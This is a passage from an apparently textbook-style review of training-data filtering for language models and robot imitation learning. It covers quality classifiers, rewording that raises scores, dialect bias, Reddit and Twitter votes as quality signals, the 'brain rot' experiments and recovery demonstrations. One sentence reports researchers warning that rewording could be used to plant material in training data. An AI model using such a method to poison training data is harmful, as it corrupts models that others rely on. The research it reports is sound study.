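Nait Saada and colleagues advise developers to use quality filters mainly to remove bad text at scale, rather than to select what they call a tiny "golden" subset. Small, excellent collections are more useful for training a filter than for training a language model, because they lack the range of subjects and styles found in a large crawl.

This advice seems to conflict with the finding that accuracy kept rising as the filter tightened. A test of what "better" text means supports it. If one dataset is cleaner than another in a way that matters for learning, a model trained on the clean text should predict even the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text does. With perfect training this could never happen, because no data is better for learning to predict a distribution than samples from that distribution. In practice training is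 imperfect, and clean text can be easier to learn from.

The researchers first created dirty text by shuffling the words of some documents. As expected, models trained on less-shuffled text mostly did better on more-shuffled text than models trained on the more-shuffled text itself. This ordering disappeared when they sorted web documents into bands by classifier score. Both the bottom 30% and the top 5% of documents were worse training data than bands in the middle. A model trained on average-scoring documents predicted the top 5% better than a model trained on that top 5%, perhaps because the middle bands are more varied.

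The classifier also picked up features unrelated to quality, much as the company's speed score rewards a driver for running a red light. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier learned to give short documents high scores. Changing which OpenOrca documents it trained on did not help. The bias went away only when the researchers chose shorter web documents for the other class.

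A German project offers some independent support for removing noise. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, adapted FineWeb-Edu's method to German and trained copies of a 2.7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens each. Keeping only pages scoring at least 1 out of 5 did not improve on lightly cleaned text. A threshold of 2 brought a measurable gain, and a threshold of 3 brought no further gain. Pages scoring below 2 were often advertisements, social media activity logs or index pages.

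### Wikipedia style and educational value

In a May 2026 paper, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much style alone can change a web page's quality score. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The rewriting raised the mean score from 1.19 to 1.49 on FineWeb-Edu's scorer and from about 1.2 to 1.6 on two scorers from Nemotron-CC.

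With a threshold of 3, all three filters let in reworded pages whose originals had scored 2 or less. According to the paper's abstract, rewording would reverse FineWeb-Edu's decision for about 7% of documents, but the detailed results give 6% for FineWeb-Edu and just over 7% for one of the Nemotron-CC scorers. The researchers then tested FineWeb-Edu on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and rewording raised the average score in every one. They warn that someone could use rewording to plant material in training data.

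Some of the problem comes from the language model whose grades the scorer learned to copy. Three people rated each of 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's grading instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. The researchers chose these pages from those whose scores changed most after rewording, so the gap for typical pages is probably smaller. Another limitation is that the raters were all students on one master's course.

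Rewording can make text easier to learn from, so a higher score after rewording is not necessarily a mistake. Gold and colleagues had a language model rewrite German pages that scored between 1.5 and 2 as textbook passages or blog posts. A model trained only on the rewritten pages did about as well as models trained on pages that originally scored above 2 or 3. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train models on their reworded pages, so their experiment shows what changes the score but not how much harm this does. The more serious problem is that a false page is still false after rewording, even if its score rises.

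Experiments across languages raise the same question about style. Turki and colleagues trained a classifier only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, and used it to filter French text. It ranked French pages much as a French classifier did (a rank correlation of 0.88), and a model trained on its selection scored higher on average than one trained on the French classifier's selection. Turki and colleagues say they cannot determine whether the classifier detects features of good writing that many languages share or formatting common to the reference sets, such as Wikipedia's markup.

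### Whose writing the filters favor

Under the ratio formula, a filter can exclude a whole group of writers without measuring how well they write. Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of the crawl and 0.1% of the reference set. A typical document in that dialect has a ratio of 0.1 and a score of 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so a strict filter will remove it however good it is.

Gururangan and colleagues found in 2022 that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and on an open copy of WebText tended to favor text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. A 2024 study by Lucy and colleagues found that quality filters often systematically exclude particular communities and topics. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites both studies. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that classifiers may remove good text written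 in dialect or colloquial language.

*Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that African American Language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in open training corpora. It also cites earlier evidence that a banned-word list used to clean the web corpus C4 removed this variety disproportionately. Such a list is cruder than a classifier, so the result can't be assumed to apply to newer filters. However, a filter that copies a language model's judgments may also reproduce that model's preferences.

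Filters also change the mix of subjects. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that FineWeb-Edu's usual thresholds strongly favor some subjects, with science pages among the highest scoring. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, built a similar educational filter for Romanian. Pages about food and dining made up about the same share of the Romanian and English text before filtering, but the Romanian filter raised that share and the English one lowered it, even though both used the same definition of educational value. The Romanian filter still improved results on translated benchmarks.

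Filtering for quality does little to remove harmful text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that most toxic content survived several quality filters. A fluent, well-organized page can be hateful, and a classifier trained to recognize encyclopedia-like prose will not necessarily reject it. Designers who want a model to imitate people who are decent as well as articulate therefore need a separate score for harm.

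The choice of reference group also affects a model's ability. Mizrahi and colleagues ranked documents from a lightly cleaned web crawl by similarity to different collections, kept the top 10% each time, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on the selected text. The table gives the models' average accuracy on ten standard benchmarks.

| Collection that the kept text resembles | Average accuracy |
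|---|---|
| None (no ranking) | 56.0 |
| GitHub (code) | 52.3 |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 52.6 |
| English Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 56.3 |
| DCLM's reference set | 60.2 |
| 39 other benchmarks | 60.9 |

Selecting text that resembles Wikipedia, which several early filters used as their reference set, gave no improvement here, and selecting text that resembles scientific papers made the models worse. The tests consist mostly of short questions, and DCLM's reference set consists largely of questions and answers, so some of its advantage may come from sharing a format with the tests. When Mizrahi and colleagues selected text to target the ten benchmarks directly, the resulting model scored highest on them. On the other 39 benchmarks it scored 44.2, compared with 46.4 for a model trained on text selected for those 39 and 46.3 for one trained on text selected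 with DCLM's filter.

### How tight a filter should be

In the filtered-cloning bound, a stricter filter leaves better examples but fewer of them. For language models, web text is so plentiful that computing power is often the tighter limit. A developer with enough computing power to train on only 20 billion tokens can choose them from the top few percent of a crawl with little loss of quantity, but one training on trillions may run out of filtered text and have to repeat it.

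Mizrahi and colleagues found a trend that fits this account. Keeping the top 3% of text worked best for models trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations), and they extrapolated that the top 30% would be best at 10²³ FLOPs. The largest models behind the trend used less than a tenth of that computation. The trend appeared even though no text was repeated, so a shortage of filtered text can't be the whole explanation. Nait Saada and colleagues ran a similar comparison with ordinary reference sets and saw no clear trend after allowing for noise. They suspect that the extrapolation explains the disagreement.

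*Curió-Edu 7B* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) found the opposite relation to model size. The researchers continued training two existing models on Portuguese web text. One version of each model trained on 10 billion tokens of educational and scientific text in two passes, while the other versions trained on unfiltered text. The table gives scores on a collection of more than 40 Portuguese tasks.

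| Model size | Filtered text, 20 billion tokens | Unfiltered text, 20 billion tokens | Unfiltered text, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 37.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 13.7 | 13.0 | 14.4 |

The larger model did better with filtered text than with five times as much unfiltered text, but the smaller one did not. Almeida and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to benefit from better text. Their models had already trained on other data, mostly English, and so needed less breadth from the Portuguese text, which makes the result a poor guide to training from scratch. The paper also contains a discrepancy, since its text gives 36.3 instead of 37.6 for the larger model trained on filtered text.

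Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) go furthest, concluding in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that with enough computation it is best not to filter at all. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most of these datasets, and applied five filters to it. These ranged from a simple check for English, which left 28% of the tokens, to DCLM's full procedure, which left 2.1%. For each version, they trained models of many sizes for many lengths of time and compared the best loss on three collections of cleaner text.

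The unfiltered sample was the worst choice when training used little computation. With more computation, it eventually beat all five filters for models with at least 330 million parameters, but a 15-million-parameter model trained on it showed no sign of catching up with most of them. The small scale explains part of this result, because DCLM's filter left only about 14 million tokens, and a large model soon learns all it can from so few. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and RefinedWeb, a milder filter that keeps 13% of the text. For a billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text did better after one pass over the smallest sample and after about ten passes over the largest.

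From these crossing points, they estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of the crawl would beat training on RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOPs. They put the largest training runs they know of near 5 × 10²⁶, about 2,000 times less, so by their estimate filtering is still useful for today's models. The estimate does not directly cover stricter filters such as DCLM's at that scale.

Mohri and colleagues also added documents with their words in random order to the training data. These lowered the performance of small models, but a 330-million-parameter model trained for long enough did better with them than without. Shuffled text still carries some information, since a shuffled page about France still has "France" and "Paris" close together. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to do more damage than noise, so they searched the crawl for pages related to test questions in four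 subjects. Pages that supported the right answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

These results measure how well a model predicts text, and better prediction doesn't make a model write only good text. In the experiment with shuffled documents, the extra documents improved prediction over whole documents but not of the first word, because at that point the model can't tell whether the document will be shuffled. A model trained on everything can keep good and bad writing apart only when the text so far shows which kind it is. This supports using the quality tokens described in the previous section, which give the model this information at the start.

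## Upvotes, popularity and engagement as measures of quality

A quality classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles its reference set, so whoever picks that set decides whose writing the language model copies. If developers use votes instead, readers make that choice. Reddit, a forum divided into topic communities called subreddits, and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, let users vote posts up or down and publish the totals. Developers can download these human judgments instead of collecting their own.

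### Where developers have used votes

OpenAI used votes to select the training text for GPT-2 (2019). Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that their first experiments with Common Crawl ran into serious quality problems, and that checking a whole crawl by hand would have been far too expensive. Other researchers had got good results by keeping only the pages most similar to a target test, but Radford and colleagues did not want to assume in advance which tasks the model would perform.

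They therefore collected the pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (Reddit's name for its vote score), which they took as a sign that other users found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". After cleaning, the 45 million links yielded about 8 million documents (40 gigabytes of text), which they called WebText. The largest GPT-2 model beat the best earlier results on seven of eight text-prediction datasets without training on any of them. The vote filter can't explain all of the improvement, because the model also had more than ten times as many parameters as its predecessor. Other researchers soon built an open copy, OpenWebText, which *Zero-shot Text Classification With Generative Language Models* (2019) describes as using links with more than 3 karma.

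Votes have also supplied preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same question with the better one labeled. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model to score new answers, then train a language model to write answers that score highly. The *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* on Hugging Face (2023), created by Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues, contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits. They compare it with Anthropic's public preference data, which has 91,000 pairs written by machines. Its successor, *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange and has more than a million examples.

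Web filters use votes less directly. DCLM's reference set drew on the subreddit r/explainlikeimfive, and Nait Saada and colleagues count a collection of 325,000 documents from that subreddit among the "high-quality" sets they tested. The published collection includes the comments' scores, so designers can select well-received answers. A classifier trained on those answers then applies one forum's preferences to the whole crawl.

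### What a vote count measures

Reddit's scores start at 1, and each upvote adds one while each downvote subtracts one. If n people read a comment, a share u of them vote it up and a share d vote it down, its score is about

$$1 + n\,(u-d)$$

Only the difference u − d reflects how readers received the comment. Suppose one comment appears early and reaches 1,000 readers, of whom 6% upvote it and 2% downvote it, so its score is 1 + 1,000 × 0.04 = 41. A better-liked comment appears an hour later and reaches 300 readers, of whom 12% upvote it and 2% downvote it, so its score is only 1 + 300 × 0.10 = 31.

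The number of people who read a comment depends partly on its earlier votes. Reddit shows well-rated comments at the top and collapses many of the others, so a comment with an early lead gets more readers who might vote for it.

Earlier votes also change how people vote. A randomized experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) found that a high existing score makes further upvotes more likely. In *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, the Stanford dataset's creators cite that experiment and put the effect at up to 25% to 32%. In ordinary voting records, a comment that leads early and wins by a large margin may simply be better, so randomization is needed to separate this herding from quality.

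The shares u and d also depend on who is reading. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that Reddit users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western and English-speaking countries. Their dataset is narrower, since more than half of its pairs come from four subreddits, about engineering, cooking, baking and changing people's minds in debate. When they trained a model to predict votes in one subreddit, it did poorly on unrelated ones. Different subject matter explains some of this, but each community may also reward different things.

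Even a perfect measure of what readers liked would not show which answer is correct. Most comments in the dataset cite no source, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the preferred answer is not necessarily the more factual one. They also advise against using the data to teach a model to avoid harm, because they chose subreddits and posts for helpfulness and left out the toxic material needed for that training.

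### Correcting for posting time

An older comment has usually had more time to collect votes. To account for this difference in exposure, the Stanford dataset uses only pairs in which the higher-scoring comment was not posted before the other, and it labels the higher-scoring comment as better. (The first selection rule on the dataset's page reverses the posting order, but the description of the method and the data fields agree on the version given here.)

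In the example above, the early comment has 41 points and the late one has 31. The rule discards this pair because the early comment might have scored higher only because more people saw it. If the late comment had reached 450 readers instead of 300, it would have scored 46, and the pair would have entered the dataset with the late comment correctly labeled as the better one.

The rule fails when the later comment gets more readers. Suppose a third comment, also posted after the first, pleases a smaller share of its readers, with 5% voting it up and 2% voting it down. By luck, its first few readers all vote it up, Reddit moves it to the top, and 2,000 people read it. It scores 61, and the dataset records it as better than the first comment.

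In the discussion thread, the dataset's creators concede that early voters have outsized influence because they decide which comment benefits from sorting and herding. They maintain that the direction of each preference is still valid, since the winning comment must have overcome these biases at some point. But the third comment overcame them with a few lucky votes, so this defense does not cover every case.

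They also argue that the problem is small in practice, because models trained on their data predict its labels about as accurately as models trained on Anthropic's data predict Anthropic's labels. This shows that the text of the comments explains much of the voting, but not that the votes track quality. If Reddit users consistently preferred jokes to careful answers, a model could predict that too. Even a model with 3 billion parameters picked the preferred comment only 72.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and one with 780 million parameters reached 72.0%. The small gain from a model almost four times as large suggests that much of the remaining variation comes from factors outside the text, such as timing and luck.

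To reduce this noise, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest training only on pairs in which one score is at least twice the other, with no more than five pairs from any post. In the cooking subreddit, a model trained on this smaller dataset was more accurate even on pairs with closer scores. Filtered cloning similarly discards some data to improve the quality of the rest.

The ratio is a rough guide to certainty, though. A pair scoring 4 and 2 passes the test with three upvotes against one. If readers liked both comments equally and saw them equally often, four upvotes would split at least that unevenly 62.5% of the time. A pair scoring 190 and 100 fails the test, although independent voters would almost never produce such a gap by chance. A statistical test on the number of votes would be better, but it would overstate the certainty of large gaps because herding makes voters less independent.

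### The "brain rot" experiments

Posts on Twitter (now X) provide a harsher test of popularity as a measure of quality. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, October 2025) reported the effects of further training finished language models on such posts. "Brain rot" is a popular term for the effect of too much trivial online content on people.

Their main definition of junk was a post with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and at most 500 of these reactions. Each set contained about 1.22 million tokens. The researchers trained four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on one set or a mixture of the two, for three passes. They then trained every model on the same 5,000 examples of following instructions, to give any model that had only lost the ability to answer questions a chance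 to recover it.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, one of the four models. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which the model answered after being prompted to reason step by step. RULER tests how well a model finds and combines information in long texts. The risk score rates the model's responses to harmful requests, and higher is worse. The two extra comparisons use the same amount of text, one from randomly chosen Twitter posts and the other from the web corpus C4.

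| Added training text | ARC-Challenge | RULER | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, less popular posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| General web text (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

(The paper's abstract gives a steeper fall on ARC-Challenge, from 74.9 to 57.2. It uses a different figure for the control from the one in most of the paper's comparisons.)

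Short, popular posts did the most damage on every test, but much of the damage did not depend on popularity. Random posts did about half as much damage as short, popular ones on ARC-Challenge and more than three-quarters as much on the other two measures. Ordinary web text lowered the model's ARC-Challenge score by more than ten points, so some of the decline comes from retraining a finished model on almost any text.

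### Popularity, length and content

Xing and colleagues then separated the two parts of their definition, length and popularity. They trained one pair of models by length, one on short posts and the other on long posts, regardless of popularity. They trained another pair by popularity, one on posts with more than 500 reactions and the other on posts with none, regardless of length.

| Comparison | ARC-Challenge | RULER | Risk score |
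|---|---|---|---|
| Long posts → short posts | 75.2 → 65.2 | 90.1 → 73.2 | 61.2 → 89.8 |
| Ignored posts → popular posts | 70.7 → 54.1 | 83.9 → 70.2 | 64.8 → 71.2 |

Training on popular posts did more harm to reasoning, while training on short posts did more harm to safety and somewhat more to the handling of long texts. The second row is more troubling for anyone who wants to select by votes, because posts that nobody reacted to were better training material than posts with hundreds of reactions.

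The effect of content was weaker. In a separate experiment, the researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini sort posts by quality. It marked posts as junk if they contained clickbait, conspiracy theories, unsupported claims or boasts about an enviable lifestyle. Its labels agreed with those of three human annotators for 76% of posts. After training on the junk posts, the model scored 67.7 on ARC-Challenge, compared with 76.6 after training on the high-quality posts. The drop disappeared when high-quality posts made up a fifth of the mixture. The risk score was about the same for both sets (84.4 and 83.8), and much worse than before the extra training.

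It is less clear why popular posts were so harmful. Short, popular posts scored about three times as high for negative sentiment as the control posts and about five times as high for anger. Xing and colleagues treat such differences as possible explanations but do not claim to have shown cause. Repetition does not explain the harm, because about a fifth of the control posts were near-copies of one another, compared with 6% of the junk posts.

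The errors fit a simpler explanation, that the model imitated the form of what it read. When the model trained on short, popular posts got a science question wrong, it gave no reasoning in 75% of cases, compared with 30% for the model trained on posts selected only for shortness. Asking the damaged model to criticize its own answers raised its error rate, but after six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini it skipped steps about as often as it had originally. Further training helped only partly, and after ten times as many instruction examples the model was still 17.3 points below its original score on ARC-Challenge.

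### How far the result reaches

Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive of the four models, so its losses overstate the typical effect. Qwen3 4B, a newer and smaller model, scored 93.3 on RULER after training on short, popular posts and 94.1 after training on the control posts. On a personality test, Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on the short, popular posts, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control posts. The score barely moved in the 7-billion-parameter model, so the psychopathy result is mainly about Llama.

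The gap between junk and control also depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. When Xing and colleagues cut it to a tenth of its usual value, the gap on RULER shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. Model size made little difference on ARC-Challenge without step-by-step reasoning, where Llama 3 70B lost 5 points and the 8B model lost 6.

These results come from updating a finished model only on posts from one platform. A developer training a model from scratch would mix such posts into a much larger body of text, and Xing and colleagues say their experiments do not simulate this. They also caution against extending the results to other social media, especially Reddit, which they describe as having longer arguments and explanations. The results aren't direct evidence against WebText either, because it used votes to select the pages that posts linked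 to and left the posts themselves out of the training text.

### Engagement and what people say they value

Reddit readers can lower the score of a comment they dislike. The popularity measure in the brain rot experiments only adds up likes, retweets, replies and quotes, so a reply calling a post a lie raises its popularity as much as a like does. This kind of engagement measures whether people reacted to a post, not whether they would call it good if asked.

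Xing and colleagues found little correlation between a Twitter post's popularity and its rated quality. Length correlated much more strongly with the ratings, but a language model did the rating, and language models tend to prefer longer text. Popularity may also come from the author's following, since even a dull post by a famous account can collect 500 reactions.

Platforms can widen the gap between popularity and quality. Twitter's recommendation system, for example, aims at engagement, so it shows more people the posts that provoke reactions. Xing and colleagues cite Milli and colleagues (2025), *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, for the concern that this kind of ranking may amplify hostile emotions. The n in the vote formula then grows with the strength of the reaction, whether positive or negative. A model trained on the posts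 with the most votes imitates people at their most provocative, which is nearly the opposite of imitating the best human behavior.

### Low thresholds and expert communities

Votes are safer for rejecting the worst material than for finding the best. Since a Reddit score starts at 1, WebText's threshold of 3 required only two more upvotes than downvotes. Even this low threshold removes a lot of spam, because hardly anybody upvotes it. Herding also has little effect on such small totals.

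Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 links lead to 600 spam pages, 300 solid articles and 100 stories written to provoke outrage. If 1% of the spam, 40% of the articles and 60% of the outrage stories reach 3 karma, a threshold of 3 keeps 6 spam pages, 120 articles and 60 outrage stories, and the share of solid articles rises from 30% to 65%. Suppose also that one solid article in a thousand and one outrage story in twenty reach 500 karma. A threshold of 500 would then keep about 0.3 articles and 5 outrage stories on average, and the share of solid articles would fall to about 6%. The low threshold removes bad data without trying to pick out the best, as Nait Saada and colleagues advise.

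The choice of community also affects how well votes reflect quality. For the Stanford dataset, Ethayarajh and colleagues picked subreddits where posts ask a question, readers value answers for their helpfulness, and answers rest on something more objective than personal experience. For example, they included a forum for science questions and excluded one where people ask Americans about their lives. These rules narrow the gap between what readers like and what is good but can't close it, because most people who vote on answers to medical or legal questions are not doctors or lawyers.

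Moderators of the subreddit for history questions enforce strict rules and expect answers to cite sources, so readers vote on answers that have already met a standard. Much of the subreddit's quality is probably due to the moderators. Such strict moderation is rare among the communities in the Stanford dataset, and the history subreddit contributed only 3,541 pairs, or less than 1% of the total.

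## What is lost when mistakes and recoveries are filtered out

Driving times, classifier ratings and upvotes all score an example as a whole, so filtering on them discards a demonstrator's mistakes along with the recoveries that followed. Recovery behavior gets a person back on course after a mistake or disturbance, for example by turning around after a missed exit or braking when a child runs into the road. It takes time, so the fastest drives contain little of it. A clone may need it more than the drivers did, because it makes its own errors as well as copying theirs.

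### How small errors compound

If the cloned van takes a roundabout slightly too fast, it can end up in the wrong lane. If no recorded driver was ever in that lane at that point, the clone's next action may be little better than a guess. A bad guess takes the van further from anything in the recordings, which researchers call compounding error. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that test examples come from the same source as training examples, but a clone's own actions determine which situations it meets.

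Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task length. A simplified version of the argument starts with a clone that errs with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations that the demonstrators visited. In the worst case, its first error takes it off the recorded paths, and it then errs at every remaining step. A first error at step h therefore costs H − h + 1 mistakes, and the expected total over H steps is at most

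$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \epsilon\,(H-h+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

With ε = 0.01 and the company's 20 segments, that is 2.1 mistakes per drive, compared with 0.2 for a program that makes 20 unrelated predictions at the same error rate. On a 40-segment route, the figures are 8.2 and 0.4.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute how general this is. Because the logarithmic cloning objective fits whole drives, they can bound the clone's error over a whole drive instead of step by step. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, the clone's expected shortfall is at most of the order of

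$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Here n is the number of trajectories, R is the most reward that one trajectory can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies that the network could represent. The older analysis gives the same expression multiplied by H, the length of the task. In a task that either succeeds or fails, R is 1 and the expression does not depend on H. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals H and the shortfall grows in proportion to H, rather than to H² as in the older analysis.

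The improvement requires one network to handle all the steps, because a separate rule for each step brings the factor H back. For demonstrators whose actions vary, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when every step earns a reward, although it disappears if single errors can be repaired with little loss of reward. To test the theory, they cloned computer-trained experts on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the clones' shortfall did not grow when the tasks were longer.

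Therefore, a task's length alone does not make cloning fail. But human drivers vary, so they fall under the harder case, and keeping only the top tenth of the drives makes this bound ten times larger. The bound also concerns how often a clone leaves the demonstrators' path, and it allows for the clone losing everything once it leaves.

### Why filtering for the best drives makes this worse

Suppose driving times on the company's route follow a bell curve with an average of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of three. Suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 drivers miss a turn and find their way back, which adds five minutes. A random half of the drives would contain about 25 of these recoveries, the fastest half about three, and the fastest tenth probably none. The same filter also removes most of the drivers who braked hard for a child.

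A clone of the fastest drives may still make fewer mistakes. Say it slips on 1% of segments but can never get back on course, while a clone of all the drives slips on 2% of segments and recovers nine times out of ten. Over 20 segments, the shares of drives that fail are

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-0.02\times 0.1)^{20}\approx 4\%$$

The filtered clone fails more than four times as often as the unfiltered one, even though it slips half as often. On a route of 100 segments, the filtered clone would fail 63% of the time and the unfiltered one 18%. The filtered clone would have to slip on only one segment in 500 to match the unfiltered one.

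These figures depend on the recovery rate. The unfiltered clone does better only if it recovers from more than half of its slips, and it has only 50 recoveries, scattered through 20,000 recorded steps, to learn from. It also learns to miss turns, because the same recordings contain the mistakes. Keeping all the data is therefore not necessarily better, and experiments are needed to measure how much a clone learns from imperfect demonstrations.

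### Mixed operators and consistent actions

The robot-arm recordings that Guo and colleagues used come from an earlier study by Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. It compared a plain clone, which uses only the current situation, with one that also uses recent steps. The table gives success rates for placing a nut on a rod, averaged over three training runs and measured at the best point in each.

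| Demonstrations | Number | Plain clone | Clone with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better operators | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Better and Worse operators | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Better and Okay operators | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Adding 100 demonstrations from the least experienced operators lowered the success rate of the clone without memory by 12 points and raised that of the clone with memory by seven. The seven-point gain is about the size of the variation between runs, but the clone with memory improved in all four comparisons of this kind, across two tasks. Memory may help because recent steps show whether a grasp has just failed, or which operator's habits the clone is following. The study did not separate recoveries from other differences between operators, so it can't show how much recoveries contributed.

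Guo and colleagues found that mixing skilled and unskilled operators hurt performance, but they kept the number of demonstrations fixed, whereas here the weaker demonstrations doubled the dataset. In the last row, 200 demonstrations from one experienced person were better than any mixture of 200. Discarding weak demonstrations therefore does the most harm when the designers have nothing to replace them with.

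Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, offer an explanation of why imperfect data can either help or hurt. They call a dataset good if the clone trained on it ends up in the same situations as the demonstrators. Write ρ for the distribution of situations that a policy visits, and ρₜ for that distribution at step t. They prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\rho_{\text{demo}}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{t,\text{clone}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{demo}}(\cdot|s)\big)\Big]$$

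Because of the weight H − t, a disagreement at the first of 20 steps counts 20 times as much as one at the last. The average is over situations the clone reaches, but training reduces disagreement only in situations the demonstrators reached. Designers can reduce the right-hand side by making the recorded actions more consistent, and so easier to copy, or by recording situations the clone is likely to reach by mistake.

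Belkhale and colleagues used hand-written control programs as demonstrators, in the nut task and in a simpler task of steering around an obstacle, and added random noise in two ways. Noise in the arm's movement pushed it off course, so the recordings showed the program responding correctly to the disturbance. Noise in the program's own actions spread the demonstrations over just as many situations but put wrong actions into the recordings.

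Disturbing the movement during demonstrations generally raised the clone's success rate until the data became too thinly spread. Adding noise to the actions instead led to lower success rates for the same spread of situations, especially with only 10 or 50 demonstrations. In the robomimic recordings, datasets with a wider variety of situations did not reliably produce better clones. A clone copies whatever actions are in the data, so unusual situations help only if the recorded response to them is good. An ideal filter would therefore remove mistakes but keep the recoveries, such as cutting a driver's missed turn and keeping the drive back to the route.

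### Collecting corrections on purpose

Even before any filtering, ordinary recordings contain few recoveries. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1% of DROID, a large robot dataset, and found that only 3.7% of those recordings showed a return to an earlier state after something went wrong. Designers who want more recoveries generally have to collect them deliberately.

The best-known method is DAgger, from 2011. Researchers let the current clone act and ask an expert what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. They add the answers to the data, retrain the clone and repeat. Because the clone's mistakes affect which situations it reaches, the new data covers the places where it goes wrong.

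The benefit shows up in a bound that Foster and colleagues give for DAgger, with a deterministic expert:

$$\frac{\mu\,H\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

μ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert acts from then on. If a missed turn delays an expert driver by at most three minutes, μ is 3 however long the route is. A clone trained on no examples of drivers turning back could make the same mistake and stay off course for the rest of the drive. Foster and colleagues nevertheless prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on cloning with the logarithmic objective. They think the practical advantages of interactive methods may have other sources, such as exploration.

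HG-DAgger adapts DAgger to human operators, who watch the robot and take over when it goes wrong. RaC, short for recovery and correction, adds two rules. The operator must first move the robot back to a familiar state, then complete the current step of the task. The attempt then ends, because continuing would record later steps from situations the robot would not have reached by itself. RaC trains the robot by ordinary cloning on full demonstrations, the robot's unaided successes and the operators' interventions.

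Moving back undoes progress, so a score that rewards progress at every moment would mark it as bad behavior. But it lets the robot try again. If each attempt succeeds half the time and the robot can always back out of a failure, it will succeed within three attempts 87.5% of the time. Hu and colleagues argue that backing out is also easier to learn than the task, because a robot can return to many acceptable earlier states but a shirt fits on a hanger in only a few ways.

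On a shirt-hanging task with two robot arms, RaC succeeded 78.3% of the time after five hours of data collection. An earlier project by another group reached 75.0% on a similar task after about 89 hours and 5,345 demonstrations, but the robots and setups differed, so the comparison is only rough. In their own lab, Hu and colleagues found that RaC needed at most half as much data as training on full demonstrations to reach the same performance on this task, and it consistently beat HG-DAgger.

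In a simulated assembly task, operators working without the rule about going back first recorded three corrections for every recovery, and ten for every recovery in later rounds. With the rule, they recorded between one and two corrections for every recovery. Policies that recovered more often also succeeded more often, but they came from later rounds of training and had seen more data of every kind.

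*EgoRecovery* (July 2026) contains the most direct test of training on successes alone. Ge, Zhou and colleagues trained robots on four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a brush into a cup, then started them in either the normal position or a staged failure. Each figure in the table averages 80 attempts.

| Training data | Success from normal start | Success from failure |
|---|---|---|
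| 50 successful robot demonstrations | 37.5% | 0.0% |
| The same, plus 300 successful human demonstrations | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| 50 successful and 50 recovery robot demonstrations | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| The same, plus 300 human recoveries mixed in | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same data, trained with EgoRecovery | 80.0% | 85.0% |

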